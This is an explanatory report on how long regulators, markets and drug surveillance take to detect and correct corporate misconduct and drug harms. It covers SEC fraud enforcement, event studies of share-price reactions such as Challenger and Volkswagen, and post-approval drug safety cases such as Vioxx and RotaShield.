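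In 2010, Congress set a deadline for part of this process. Under the U.S. Code's *Deadline for completing enforcement investigations and compliance examinations and inspections*, SEC staff must file a case or decide against one within 180 days of a Wells notice, with exceptions for complex cases. The notice usually comes near the end of an investigation, so the deadline does not limit the two years before the notice.

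Regulators also offer companies lower penalties for cooperating, partly to speed up investigations. Files and colleagues estimate that credit for cooperation cuts a company's penalty by about 35 percent but raises the chance that regulators charge the company from 75.7 to 87.5 percent. The study didn't measure the speed of investigations, so it can't show whether the policy shortens them. Cooperation also didn't indicate that a company had caught its fraud early, since violations at cooperating companies had lasted 46 months, compared with 31 at the others.

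### Dating the first news

Many studies of fraud take their dates from one of four standard databases: two of corrected accounts, one of investors' lawsuits and one of SEC accounting releases. Karpoff, Koester and colleagues (2014), in *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research*, checked these databases against 1,099 case histories they compiled from news reports, company filings and legal records. Depending on the database, the first date recorded for a case came an average of 150 to 1,017 days after the public first learned of the misconduct.

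An error of this size can change which institution looks slow. Suppose a company starts falsifying its accounts in January 2000, the fraud becomes public in January 2003 and the SEC issues its first release in October 2005. A researcher who treats the release as the first news of the fraud will record almost six years of undetected fraud instead of three. The SEC will also appear to have acted immediately, when it took nearly three years.

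The databases also omit many events they should contain, from 17 percent of the lawsuits to 80 percent of the corrections in one of the two restatement databases. The hand-built histories are better, but they cover only cases the SEC chose to bring. Karpoff and colleagues warn that this choice depends partly on a company's distance from an SEC office and the career concerns of the agency's lawyers.

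### Why frauds end after the annual audit

Black, Nilsson and colleagues (2018), in *Information Production, Misconduct Effort, and the Duration of Financial Misrepresentation*, studied what ends a fraud. They selected 191 cases with fraud charges and clear dates from SEC accounting releases from 1982 to 2012. The false reporting lasted 7.5 quarters on average. It ended within six quarters in 55 percent of cases, and the longest lasted 31 quarters.

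The study estimates a hazard rate, which here means the chance that a fraud still going on ends in the current quarter. A fraud that lasts six quarters supplies six observations, five in which it continued and one in which it ended. The 191 frauds supply 1,439 such quarters, so the average hazard rate is 191 divided by 1,439, or about 13 percent. The model then relates the hazard rate h to the features of each quarter:

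log(−log(1 − h)) = b·x + g(j)

x stands for features such as the company's size and whether auditors had checked the accounts, b is the weight of each feature, and g(j) lets the rate change with j, the number of quarters the fraud has lasted. The logarithms keep h between 0 and 1.

In a simpler theoretical model from the same paper, more frequent reporting should shorten frauds. Each time a company publishes accounts, there is a chance p that an auditor or analyst notices something suspicious. Regulators or directors step in only after such a signal, because intervening is expensive. If p stays constant, a fraud lasts 1/p reports on average. With p at 13.3 percent, that is 7.5 reports, which takes almost two years if the company reports quarterly but less than eight months if it reports monthly. The difference would be smaller if monthly accounts contained less information or if readers looked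 at each one less carefully.

American companies publish accounts every quarter, but only the annual ones require a full audit. A typical fraud in its sixth quarter had an estimated 11.7 percent chance of ending in an ordinary quarter, 17.2 percent in the audited fourth quarter of the company's year, and 38.4 percent if the auditor had added explanatory language to the report. This language often looks harmless, such as a note that the company has changed an accounting method. Auditors expose only about a tenth of frauds, so Black and colleagues think audit reports mostly work by prompting other people to look harder.

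Other signals had similar effects. In the year after a company announced a change of auditor, a fraud in its sixth quarter had an 18.8 percent chance of ending, compared with 10.4 percent otherwise. The chance was 12.3 percent if at least one financial analyst followed the company and 6.6 percent if none did. Additional analysts didn't raise it, possibly because investors take new coverage as a sign that a company is sound. Large accounting firms didn't end frauds any faster than smaller ones.

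More frequent audits might moderately increase the share of frauds that end within a year. If the sixth-quarter rates applied all year, 43 percent of frauds would end within a year with three ordinary quarters and one audited quarter, compared with 53 percent if all four quarters had the audited rate. This estimate assumes that the audit causes the difference and that managers don't adapt.

Managers seem to adapt to the annual audit. Fifty-seven percent of frauds started in the first fiscal quarter, when the next audit is furthest away, compared with the 25 percent expected if they began at random. These frauds lasted over five quarters longer than the others, and in the sixth quarter their chance of ending was 19.6 percentage points lower. Black and colleagues interpret an early start as a sign of planning. Frauds also lasted longer if they affected more parts of the accounts, perhaps because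 managers had made the false figures agree with one another.

The timing could reflect how the SEC dates frauds. If it described some by fiscal year, they would appear to begin in the first quarter and end in the fourth regardless of what the managers had planned. The result on explanatory language is harder to explain this way because it compares audited quarters with each other. But auditors may add such language more often at companies already in trouble, so the language may not be what ends the fraud. The evidence that correction follows the reporting calendar is good, but not experimental.

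### Frauds nobody catches

Karpoff and colleagues roughly estimated how many frauds the SEC misses by comparing the 585 enforcement actions they studied with the 1,455 companies that corrected past accounts over the same years. The SEC caught 40 percent of frauds if every correction involved misconduct, and 80 percent if half were innocent.

Both figures are probably far too high, because a company that has corrected its accounts has already revealed the error. The calculation is closer to the chance that the SEC acts on a known problem than to the chance that anyone discovers a hidden one. The enforcement actions also don't match the corrections well. In 1981 there were ten actions and three corrections, which would imply that the SEC caught 333 percent of frauds. Karpoff and colleagues say that there is no solid information on the rate.

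Dyck, Morse and Zingales used a better method in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, and all its clients had to hire new auditors. Those auditors, along with investors and journalists, had strong reasons to look for old frauds. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, the extra fraud found among them shows how much normally stays hidden. For example, if fraud was found at 6 percent of Andersen's former clients and 2 percent of other companies, normal scrutiny would catch at most one fraud in three.

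The study found that about one in three frauds is detected, and it estimates that around 10 percent of large American public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. These results depend on Andersen's clients having been typical, which is debatable because the firm became notorious for bad auditing, although the study found little evidence that its clients were worse than other companies. If the new auditors also missed some frauds, the true detection rate is lower. Most frauds may therefore have no correction lag to measure, because they end without anyone outside the company noticing them.

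### Wells Fargo's sham accounts

The American bank Wells Fargo set its branch staff such high sales targets that many opened accounts and ordered credit cards customers had not asked for. In a February 2020 settlement with the Justice Department and the SEC, the bank admitted that this had gone on from 2002 to 2016 and that some senior managers had known of it as early as 2002. It had fired about 5,300 employees over five years for such practices but kept the targets.

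The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main federal supervisor, knew in January 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about staff manipulating the sales system. Its own review in 2017 found no record that examiners had looked into the cause. The *Los Angeles Times* described the pressure on staff in December 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued the bank in May 2015.

On 8 September 2016, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Comptroller and the city announced penalties of $185 million against Wells Fargo. The bank ended its sales targets for branch staff on 1 October. The correction lag was therefore about 14 years, with less than three of them after the newspaper report. In 2017, the bank estimated that staff might have opened as many as 3.5 million unauthorized accounts since 2009.

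Thousands of employees could see what was happening, so detection wasn't the problem. But the harm to each customer was usually small. The bank's first refunds averaged about $25, and hardly anyone sues over that amount, so Shavell's model would predict too little care. The Comptroller could have acted in the early years, but the CFPB could not have, since it opened only in July 2011.

Later penalties were much larger. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its end-of-2017 size until it improved its management, and lifted the limit in June 2025. The bank paid another $3 billion in the 2020 settlement. Both penalties came after the bank had dropped the sales targets, so they could deter future misconduct but not shorten this episode.

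### Enforcement since 2025

In February 2025 the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop most of their work. The next month, the bureau dropped a lawsuit it had filed in December 2024, in which it accused Wells Fargo, two other large banks and the operator of the Zelle payment network of failing to protect customers from fraud.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also polices unfair treatment of consumers, has continued to bring large cases, but they take years. In March 2021, it began investigating whether Amazon had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made it hard to cancel. Amazon simplified cancellation in April 2023, two months before the FTC sued, and in September 2025 agreed to pay $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. As in many accounting cases, part of the practice changed before the regulator filed a case, though here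 the investigation was probably the reason.

The number of SEC cases has fallen sharply. The agency filed 456 actions in fiscal 2025, which Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen describe as the lowest number in at least 20 years. Of these, 303 were "standalone" actions, meaning new cases rather than follow-ups to earlier ones or actions over missing reports. That was 30 percent fewer than the year before, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026). In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the agency filed 235 standalone actions (SEC, 2026), about 45 percent fewer than two years earlier. Actions against public companies fell by 71 percent that year (Randall, *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*, 2026).

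The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, says the number of actions is not the most telling measure of enforcement. In a release that RegAlert reposted, the agency argues that the previous leadership rushed out cases before the presidential inauguration in January 2025 and that some lacked a sound legal basis. It says it now concentrates on fraud cases, which often take two years or more to produce results. If so, some cases it has started since the change will not appear in the figures until 2027 or later.

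A smaller caseload could make the SEC look faster, because investigators would have more time for each case and might choose the easier ones. The cases they declined would not count toward the average time to act. In fiscal 2025 the SEC disclosed for the first time how many matters it had closed without action. Cooley puts the number at 1,095, more than three for every standalone case the SEC filed. Many of those companies had presumably done nothing wrong, but the total doesn't show how many.

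## How fast markets punish revealed misconduct

In accounting fraud cases, share prices fall on the day the fraud first becomes public, usually more than two years before the SEC's first charge. Shareholders often lose far more than the company later pays in fines. But prices fall only after someone exposes the misconduct, and the size of the fall seems to depend on who the victims are.

### How an event study works

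Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to misconduct. Researchers use an event study to isolate the effect of one piece of news. They first find the day on which investors learned of it, then use earlier data to estimate how the share normally moves with the market. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, used 260 trading days ending two days before the news. The abnormal return is the part of the day's return that the market's movement does not explain:

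AR = R − (α + β · M)

R is the share's return that day and M is the market's return. α is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move, and β is the percentage the share usually moves when the market moves by 1 percent.

Suppose α is 0.02 percent and β is 1.2. On the day of the news, the market falls 1 percent and the share falls 8 percent. The share's normal return would have been 0.02 − 1.2 = −1.18 percent, so its abnormal return is −8 + 1.18 = −6.82 percent. If the company was worth $10 billion the day before, the news cost its shareholders $682 million. Researchers average abnormal returns over many companies, and often add them up over several days in case the news leaked early or investors took time to absorb it.

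Measuring how fast markets punish fraud requires knowing when the news first became public. Some databases put that date months or years too late, so a researcher who relied on them would measure an ordinary day's trading and conclude that investors didn't react.

### The Challenger disaster

The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11.39 am on 28 January 1986. *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) tracks the share prices of the shuttle's four main contractors minute by minute. The news reached the Dow Jones wire at 11.47. By noon, Lockheed and Rockwell had each fallen almost 6 percent and Martin Marietta about 3 percent. The New York Stock Exchange had halted trading in the fourth contractor, Morton Thiokol, at 11.52 because so many people wanted to sell. Its shares next traded at 12.36 on another market, 6 percent down, and kept falling.

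The other three companies partly recovered and ended the day down by 2 to 3 percent, while Morton Thiokol lost 11.86 percent. Its abnormal return was −12.07 percent when measured against its average daily return over the previous three months, 0.21 percent, which is a simpler benchmark than the market formula. That drop was about 6.5 times the standard deviation of its daily returns, a measure of how much they usually vary. Each of the other companies had a drop of less than two standard deviations.

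At first, nobody publicly identified the cause of the Challenger disaster. Two weeks later, the physicist Richard Feynman demonstrated that the seals in the booster rockets Morton Thiokol had made for the shuttle lost their resilience in the cold. In June a presidential commission concluded that these seals had failed.

The company's market value fell by about $200 million on the day of the explosion. Maloney and Mulherin estimate that the disaster eventually cost the company about the same amount, mostly in lost profits on government contracts. The match deserves little weight because most of the estimate depends on an assumed profit margin of 10 percent.

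NASA also accounted for a larger share of Morton Thiokol's sales, 18 percent compared with 9 to 12 percent for the other three companies. Maloney and Mulherin calculate that this would explain a fall of only about 4.5 percent. They could not work out which traders knew what. The case is good evidence that prices can react within minutes, but weaker evidence that the responsible company's stock usually falls most, since a random guess among four companies would be right a quarter of the time.

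### What investors lose in accounting fraud

The best evidence on the size of the reaction comes from the 585 enforcement actions that Karpoff and colleagues followed. They measured the reaction by subtracting the market's return from the share's return on each announcement day.

| Announcement | Mean abnormal return | Median abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger event | −25.24% | −17.57% |
| Company discloses an inquiry or investigation | −14.41% | −9.65% |
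| Regulators' first public action | −9.60% | −3.43% |
| Investors file a class action | −8.85% | −5.27% |
| Regulators resolve the case | −4.90% | −2.31% |

Share prices fell most on the first news of misconduct but kept falling at later stages, so investors had not foreseen everything that followed. The averages cover only cases that led to charges. They also leave out companies whose shares had stopped trading, and those companies were probably in the worst condition.

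Across all the announcements, the 384 companies with enough data lost an average of 38 percent of their value, or $152.5 billion in total. Karpoff and colleagues attributed 24.5 percent of this loss to the correction of inflated value, about 9 percent to fines and class action settlements, and the remaining 66.6 percent to lost reputation. Lost reputation here means that customers, suppliers and lenders would offer the company worse terms in future.

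Nobody observes lost reputation directly. It is whatever remains after subtracting the other parts:

lost reputation = total loss − correction of inflated value − fines − settlements

Suppose a company reports assets of $100 million, and investors value it at 1.5 times that, or $150 million. Its managers add $10 million of false assets, which raises its market value to $165 million. When the fraud comes out, the value falls to $104 million, and the company later pays $5 million in penalties. Of the $61 million loss, $15 million corrects the inflated value, $5 million covers the penalties, and the other $41 million counts as lost reputation. These proportions are close to the averages in the study.

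The calculation assumes that investors correctly predicted the penalties on average, and that the correction depends only on the false assets. The second assumption is more doubtful, because false accounts can also make a company appear to be growing, which leads investors to pay more for all its assets. If revealing the truth lowered the ratio in the example from 1.5 to 1.2, the honest value would be $120 million and the correction $45 million, leaving only $11 million for lost reputation.

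Karpoff and colleagues estimated the correction in several other ways, including one based on restated earnings, and lost reputation remained much larger than the legal penalties. It was also the largest part of shareholders' losses at the 194 companies that survived the whole process, so it does not simply reflect the collapse of failing firms. The exact share is uncertain, but legal penalties were clearly a small part of what shareholders lost.

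A large loss for shareholders may not deter managers from misconduct. *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, by Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2018), compared what executives gained and lost in serious cases of suspected misconduct between 2003 and 2015. Share prices fell by 31 percent on average when the misconduct came out, although the researchers had chosen most of the cases because their price falls were large. The average executive gained $10 million from the misconduct and lost $26.7 million from its discovery, but 25.9 percent of executives still gained more than they lost, mainly because they kept their jobs or owned few shares. Amiram and colleagues warn that such estimates involve many subjective judgements, and the figures exclude costs such as disgrace.

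### When the victims are outsiders

A company loses reputation when the people it has cheated stop dealing with it or demand better terms, but people who never dealt with it can't do either. Lott, Karpoff and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, give the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The fishermen downstream lose their catch, but they aren't customers and can't take their business elsewhere. The company's customers get the same plating as before, so they have little reason of their own to leave.

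Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost market value when news of an environmental violation came out, but only about as much as they paid in legal penalties. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, and the first reports of an allegation lowered share values by 1.69 percent on average. Some of the loss may have come from damage to reputation, but the estimate of that part was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

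That period ended before social media and before many investors paid attention to companies' environmental records. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) therefore repeated the analysis with newer data in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*. Share prices fell even less than in the earlier data, and the average loss of reputation was still not significant.

Unlike the recent studies that report small effects, Corbet (2026) found significant negative abnormal returns after American drug companies breached environmental, social or governance standards. This finding would contradict the pollution studies only if the losses exceeded the expected legal costs and the victims were outsiders, but a drug company's victims may be its own patients.

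The comparison is cleaner in Britain, where financial regulators used to announce a case only after settling the penalty. Investors therefore learned of the misconduct and the fine at the same time, and shareholders rarely sued afterward. Armour and colleagues examined 40 such announcements from 2001 to 2011, excluding cases where the news had leaked or other events could have moved the share price.

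In 26 cases, where the harm fell on customers or investors, for example through the sale of unsuitable products, the companies' shares averaged an abnormal return of −2.62 percent over three days. In the other 14 cases, the harm fell on outsiders, for example through weak controls on money laundering, and the average abnormal return was +0.24 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the financial penalties.

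Fourteen cases are too few to rule out a loss of about 2 percent, although the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Some of the offences against outsiders were failures to report transactions properly, which may have done little visible harm. Investors might react more strongly to a company that had poisoned a town. The pollution studies are some evidence against this, but they average over many violations, most of them far smaller.

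If share prices don't penalize harm to outsiders, the law has to do more. In a VoxEU article, Armour and colleagues argue that regulators should impose much larger penalties for such misconduct.

### Volkswagen, 2015

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that turned on the full emission controls only during official tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted pollution. The EPA accused the company on Friday 18 September 2015, and Volkswagen publicly admitted the cheating that Sunday. *Spillover Effects from the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal* (Barth, Eckert and colleagues, 2021) measured an abnormal return of −17.24 percent for Volkswagen's common shares on Monday and −28.72 percent over the first two days. Shareholders lost €27.4 billion over the study's first five days.

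Volkswagen's exhaust harmed everyone who breathed it near a road, but the reputational penalty for that harm may have been smaller than this loss suggests. Barth and colleagues subtracted the €6.5 billion that Volkswagen had set aside for the scandal and treated the remaining €21 billion or so as lost reputation. But Volkswagen paid $19 billion in penalties within about two years, or roughly €17 billion at the exchange rate used in the study. If investors expected penalties of that size from the start, only about €10 billion is left for reputation, and any later payments would reduce it further.

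Volkswagen's customers were also victims, because they had bought cars that broke the law and would have to be recalled. Bachmann, in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimates that the scandal reduced American sales of other German carmakers' vehicles by 34.6 percent, even though those companies had not yet faced similar accusations. But the case can't show whether buyers would have reacted to the pollution alone, so it is consistent with the results for outsiders but not a strong test of them.

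### Before the news

Volkswagen's share price did little to end the cheating. The affected American cars dated back to 2009, and a study published in May 2014 found that two Volkswagen models far exceeded the emission limits on the road but not in the laboratory. Griffin and Lont (2018), in *Game changer?*, argue that outsiders knew much of the information before the EPA's notice. According to Barth and colleagues, Griffin and Lont found no significant market response until the notice. Barth and colleagues' own data show no unusual movement in the three weeks before the admission. Volkswagen confessed to regulators because the EPA and California threatened not to certify its 2016 diesel models for sale.

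Morton Thiokol's share price did not reflect the danger before the Challenger explosion either. The company and NASA had known of problems with the booster seals for at least a year, and the company's engineers had advised postponing the launch because of the cold. The day before the explosion, the *Wall Street Transcript* reported that analysts at the brokerage Kidder Peabody were optimistic about the company. Accounting frauds continue for about three years on average, and during that time investors value the company on its false figures.

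Investors can't react to misconduct they don't know about, so a quick fall in the share price shortens only the part of the correction lag that follows exposure. It can't shorten even that part for privately owned companies such as Purdue Pharma, which had no public share price when the first reports of OxyContin abuse appeared.

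## How fast drug surveillance finds harm after approval

Drug regulators continually search for harm after they approve a medicine, a process called post-market surveillance. Medicines are the best-measured case of correction because every study can measure the delay from a clear starting point, the approval date.

### From approval to the first safety action

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed the 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the FDA's strongest type) and safety communications (public notices about a risk). Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the medicines, or 32 percent, had at least one such event. Among those 71, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

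Of the 123 events that Downing and colleagues counted, only three were withdrawals from the market, while 61 were boxed warnings and 59 were safety communications. The 4.2 years is therefore closer to the time it took to officially recognize a harm than to the time it took to fully correct it.

Medicines that the FDA approved close to its deadline had safety events 1.9 times as often as others. But those it reviewed in under 200 days had them less than half as often as others. A short review therefore doesn't seem dangerous in itself, perhaps because the FDA finishes fastest when the evidence is clearest.

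*Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) had earlier examined 548 drugs, counting only boxed warnings and withdrawals. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, based on indirect evidence of benefit. The table compares both studies with Onakpoya and colleagues' review of withdrawn medicines.

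| Study | Medicines | Events counted | Share affected | Median time from approval or launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downing and colleagues | 222 approved 2001–2010 | Withdrawals, boxed warnings, safety communications | 32% | 4.2 years to first event |
| Lasser and colleagues | 548 approved 1975–1999 | Withdrawals, boxed warnings | 10% | 7 years for all events, 2 for withdrawals |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 cancer drugs approved 2011–2020 | The same as Downing, plus any other new warning or precaution | 69% | 2.2 years to first event |
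| Onakpoya and colleagues | 462 withdrawn in at least one country | Withdrawals | All, by design | 18 years to first withdrawal |

### Why the medians differ

Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. Most of the safety actions for the cancer drugs were ordinary additions to the label. Only six of the 52 drugs received a new boxed warning, four a safety communication and two a safety-related withdrawal. At most 12 of the 52, or 23 percent, therefore had an event by Downing's definition.

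The two figures for withdrawals, 2 years and 18 years, come from different sets of drugs. Lasser and colleagues found only 16 US withdrawals, all of drugs approved after 1974, so no lag in their study could exceed about 25 years. The worldwide review includes 176 medicines launched in 1960 or earlier, some of which had been on sale for decades before modern drug regulation existed.

Tracking drugs for longer also reveals later warnings. A follow-up study extended the American data to 748 drugs approved between 1975 and 2009. According to The Hospitalist, half of the boxed warnings in that study appeared after the drug had been on the market for 12 years.

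Lasser and colleagues list six ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, whose labels gained a boxed warning about use in pregnancy. Captopril's warning came 11.7 years after approval and benazepril's after 1.5 years, but all six first appeared in the 1993 edition of the same reference book. Doctors had been using similar drugs since 1981, so benazepril's short lag doesn't mean that anyone monitored it especially well.

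Finding a harm sooner also doesn't guarantee a quicker decision. Onakpoya and colleagues found that medicines whose adverse reactions were reported sooner after launch were not withdrawn correspondingly sooner after the report. For medicines launched after 1960, the median time was four years from launch to the first report and three years from that report to the first withdrawal.

### What a trial can miss

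Trials before approval miss many harms because they include too few people. Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug in trials and none of them develops liver failure. If each person's risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The trials can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only risks above about 1 in 1,000. A drug that caused liver failure in 1 in 2,000 people would have a 22 percent chance of causing no cases in the trials, but would cause about 500 cases among its first million users.

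A common injury is harder to recognize, because people who don't take the drug suffer it too. Researchers need to compare two groups, and the number of people required in each is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the risk without the drug and p₂ the risk with it. The 7.85 reflects the usual standards, a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. If 1 in 200 people normally has a heart attack each year and the drug doubles that to 1 in 100, a study needs to follow about 4,700 people in each group for a year. The researchers would expect 23 heart attacks in the group without the drug and 47 in the group taking it.

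A trial would need about 2.4 million people in each group to detect a doubling of a disease that normally affects 1 in 100,000 people a year, and no trial is that large. But missing the increase does less damage, since a million users would suffer about ten extra cases a year, compared with 5,000 extra heart attacks.

Rare injuries are much easier to detect when a medicine makes them many times more common. If a disorder normally affects one in a million people and 11 cases appear among a million users, the probability of seeing that many by chance is about one in 100 million. Doctors may notice the pattern before anyone runs a statistical test.

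### Reports from doctors and patients

The oldest form of surveillance is spontaneous reporting, in which doctors, patients and manufacturers tell the regulator about suspected side effects. The FDA has processed about 6 million reports a year on all the products it regulates, according to its announcement *FDA Launches New Adverse Event Look-Up Tool* (2026). Doctors report less than 10 percent of the reactions they see, according to an estimate that Lasser and colleagues cite.

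A reporting database doesn't record how many people take a drug without trouble, so analysts can't calculate a risk from it. They use disproportionality statistics instead, which compare the mix of reports for one drug with the mix for all others. One of these is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports on the drug that mention the injury, b is the number that don't, and c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. Suppose liver failure appears in 30 of a drug's 1,000 reports and in 20,000 of the 2 million reports on other drugs. The shares are 3 percent and 1 percent, so the ratio is 3. Small numbers of reports can produce high ratios by chance, so analysts often require the lower end of the ratio's estimated range to reach 2 before they call the result a signal, meaning a possible link that deserves investigation.

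These ratios are limited because they depend on what people choose to report. Publicity, for example, can multiply reports of an injury that has not become more common. The editorial *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* warns that the ratios reflect the reporting process as much as the drug, and recommends checking a signal in another country's database.

Slow reporting adds to the delay. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* examined reports of severe muscle breakdown in people taking the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin, a risk already on the label. The signal appeared five to seven months after the drug's American launch. If the FDA had received each report within 15 days of the reaction, the signal would have appeared four to seven months sooner.

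### Searching health records

In 2008 the FDA created Sentinel, a system for finding harm in insurance claims and other health records. The records stay with the insurers and other organizations that hold them. In the pilot version, according to *Use of Antidiabetic drugs during pregnancy among U.S. women with Livebirth deliveries*, a central office supplied a standard program, and each organization ran it on its own data and sent back only summary results. By July 2014 the pilot covered more than 178 million people.

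Health records include the people who took a drug and stayed well, and they show heart attacks that no doctor linked to a drug. But searching them repeatedly can create false alarms. If analysts ran 12 independent tests of a harmless drug, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they would have a 46 percent chance of at least one. Sequential tests avoid this by setting a stricter threshold that accounts for the repeated testing.

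*Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) tried such a test on old claims from nine American health plans. The test detected four of five known harms between 13 and 39 months after the simulated surveillance began, and raised no alarm for either of two control pairs of drug and injury. That is faster than the 4.2-year median, but the comparison favors the method because the researchers already knew which injuries to look for.

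A careful study of records can also take months. *Stroke and Bleeding Risks With Non–Vitamin K Oral Anticoagulants* used Sentinel data on several blood thinners, and the analysis alone ran from December 2022 to August 2023.

### Vioxx, 1999 to 2004

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. Sandra Kweder, deputy director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, told a Senate committee in 2004 that about 5,000 patients had taken it before approval with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes. Even a trial that treated 5,000 users for a full year and compared them with a group of the same size would have had a nearly one-in-five chance of missing the doubling of heart attacks in the earlier example.

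Merck's VIGOR trial then compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 patients. Heart attacks occurred in 0.5 percent of those on Vioxx and 0.1 percent of those on naproxen. The FDA received the results in June 2000. VIGOR had no placebo group because that would have left people with painful arthritis untreated. Without one, the trial couldn't show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Many people initially accepted that naproxen prevented them. The FDA did not add the findings to the label until April 2002.

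The answer came in September 2004 from a placebo-controlled trial in patients at risk of colon polyps. Patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks and strokes than those on placebo, starting after 18 months of treatment. Merck told the FDA on 28 September that it would withdraw the drug, and announced the withdrawal two days later. The correction lag was five years and four months, and more than four of those years came after the FDA had the VIGOR results.

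More than 80 million people took Vioxx, and it may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes, according to Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. Their estimate applies the polyp trial's 16 extra cases per 1,000 patients to everyone who ever took the drug. It is probably much too high, because that includes people who used it only briefly.

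Spontaneous reports were of almost no use in detecting the heart attack risk of Vioxx before it was withdrawn. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, found that the World Health Organization's database did not receive a report of a heart attack with Vioxx as a suspected cause until late 2003. The statistical signal appeared in the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. About 93 percent of the 2,422 reports the database had received by 2010 described heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal.

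Patadia and colleagues found that European health records covering 30 million people contained a signal linking Vioxx to heart attacks in the third quarter of 2000, four years before the drug was withdrawn. Vioxx users at that point had 4.5 times the heart attack rate of non-users, though the estimate later fell to about 2. The method did not adjust for other differences between the groups, so some of the early excess may reflect how ill the first users were. Waiting for data could have delayed detection by six months to a year.

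Moslemzadeh and colleagues used two methods to look for harm from Vioxx in British records. A case-control comparison, the design Doll and Hill used for smoking, produced a signal for heart attacks, strokes and heart failure combined after three years. The second method, which compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before the event with the same patient's earlier use, produced a signal after two years. It may exaggerate a new drug's risk, because growing sales make people more likely to be taking the drug in the later period even if it is harmless.

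In 2001 the FDA began discussing a study of health records with the insurer Kaiser Permanente, and it helped pay for the study that August. According to Kweder, the lead FDA researcher delivered the first draft of his report on 30 September 2004, the day Merck announced the withdrawal.

### RotaShield and the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

Two vaccines caused far fewer injuries than Vioxx, but officials stopped their use much sooner. On 31 August 1998, the FDA licensed RotaShield, which protected infants against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea. In earlier trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a dangerous blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into another. The difference could easily have been due to chance.

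By July 1999, doctors and others had reported 15 cases of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, among infants given the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending the vaccine on 16 July, ten and a half months after its approval, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later studies estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the trials would have produced only about one extra case.

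Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine received emergency authorization on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, 45 days later, the FDA and the CDC recommended a pause because six women had developed blood clots in the veins that drain the brain, along with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Americans had received nearly 7 million doses by then. Six cases were enough to prompt the pause because the combination was so unusual. American officials also knew what to look for, because European doctors had recently described the same disorder after AstraZeneca's vaccine.

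The quick halt to Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccinations lasted ten days and gave officials time to look for more cases of blood clots and tell doctors how to treat them. Vaccination then resumed with a warning about the clots. The FDA did not restrict the vaccine to a small group of people until May 2022, more than 14 months after authorizing it.

With both vaccines, as with thalidomide, the injury was distinctive and appeared soon after exposure. By contrast, a doctor treating an elderly arthritis patient for a heart attack had little reason to suspect a painkiller. Officials could also stop a vaccine with less harm to the people waiting for it when alternatives existed, as they did for COVID-19 in the United States by April 2021.

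### Faster publication and AI since 2025

In August 2025 the FDA began publishing adverse event reports for drugs daily instead of quarterly, as HealthDay's *FDA Now Providing Daily Updates on Adverse Events* (2025) reported. On 11 March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which is replacing seven databases with one. The FDA expects the new system to save about $120 million over five years, but its announcement includes no data on whether the system helps the agency find harms or act on them sooner.

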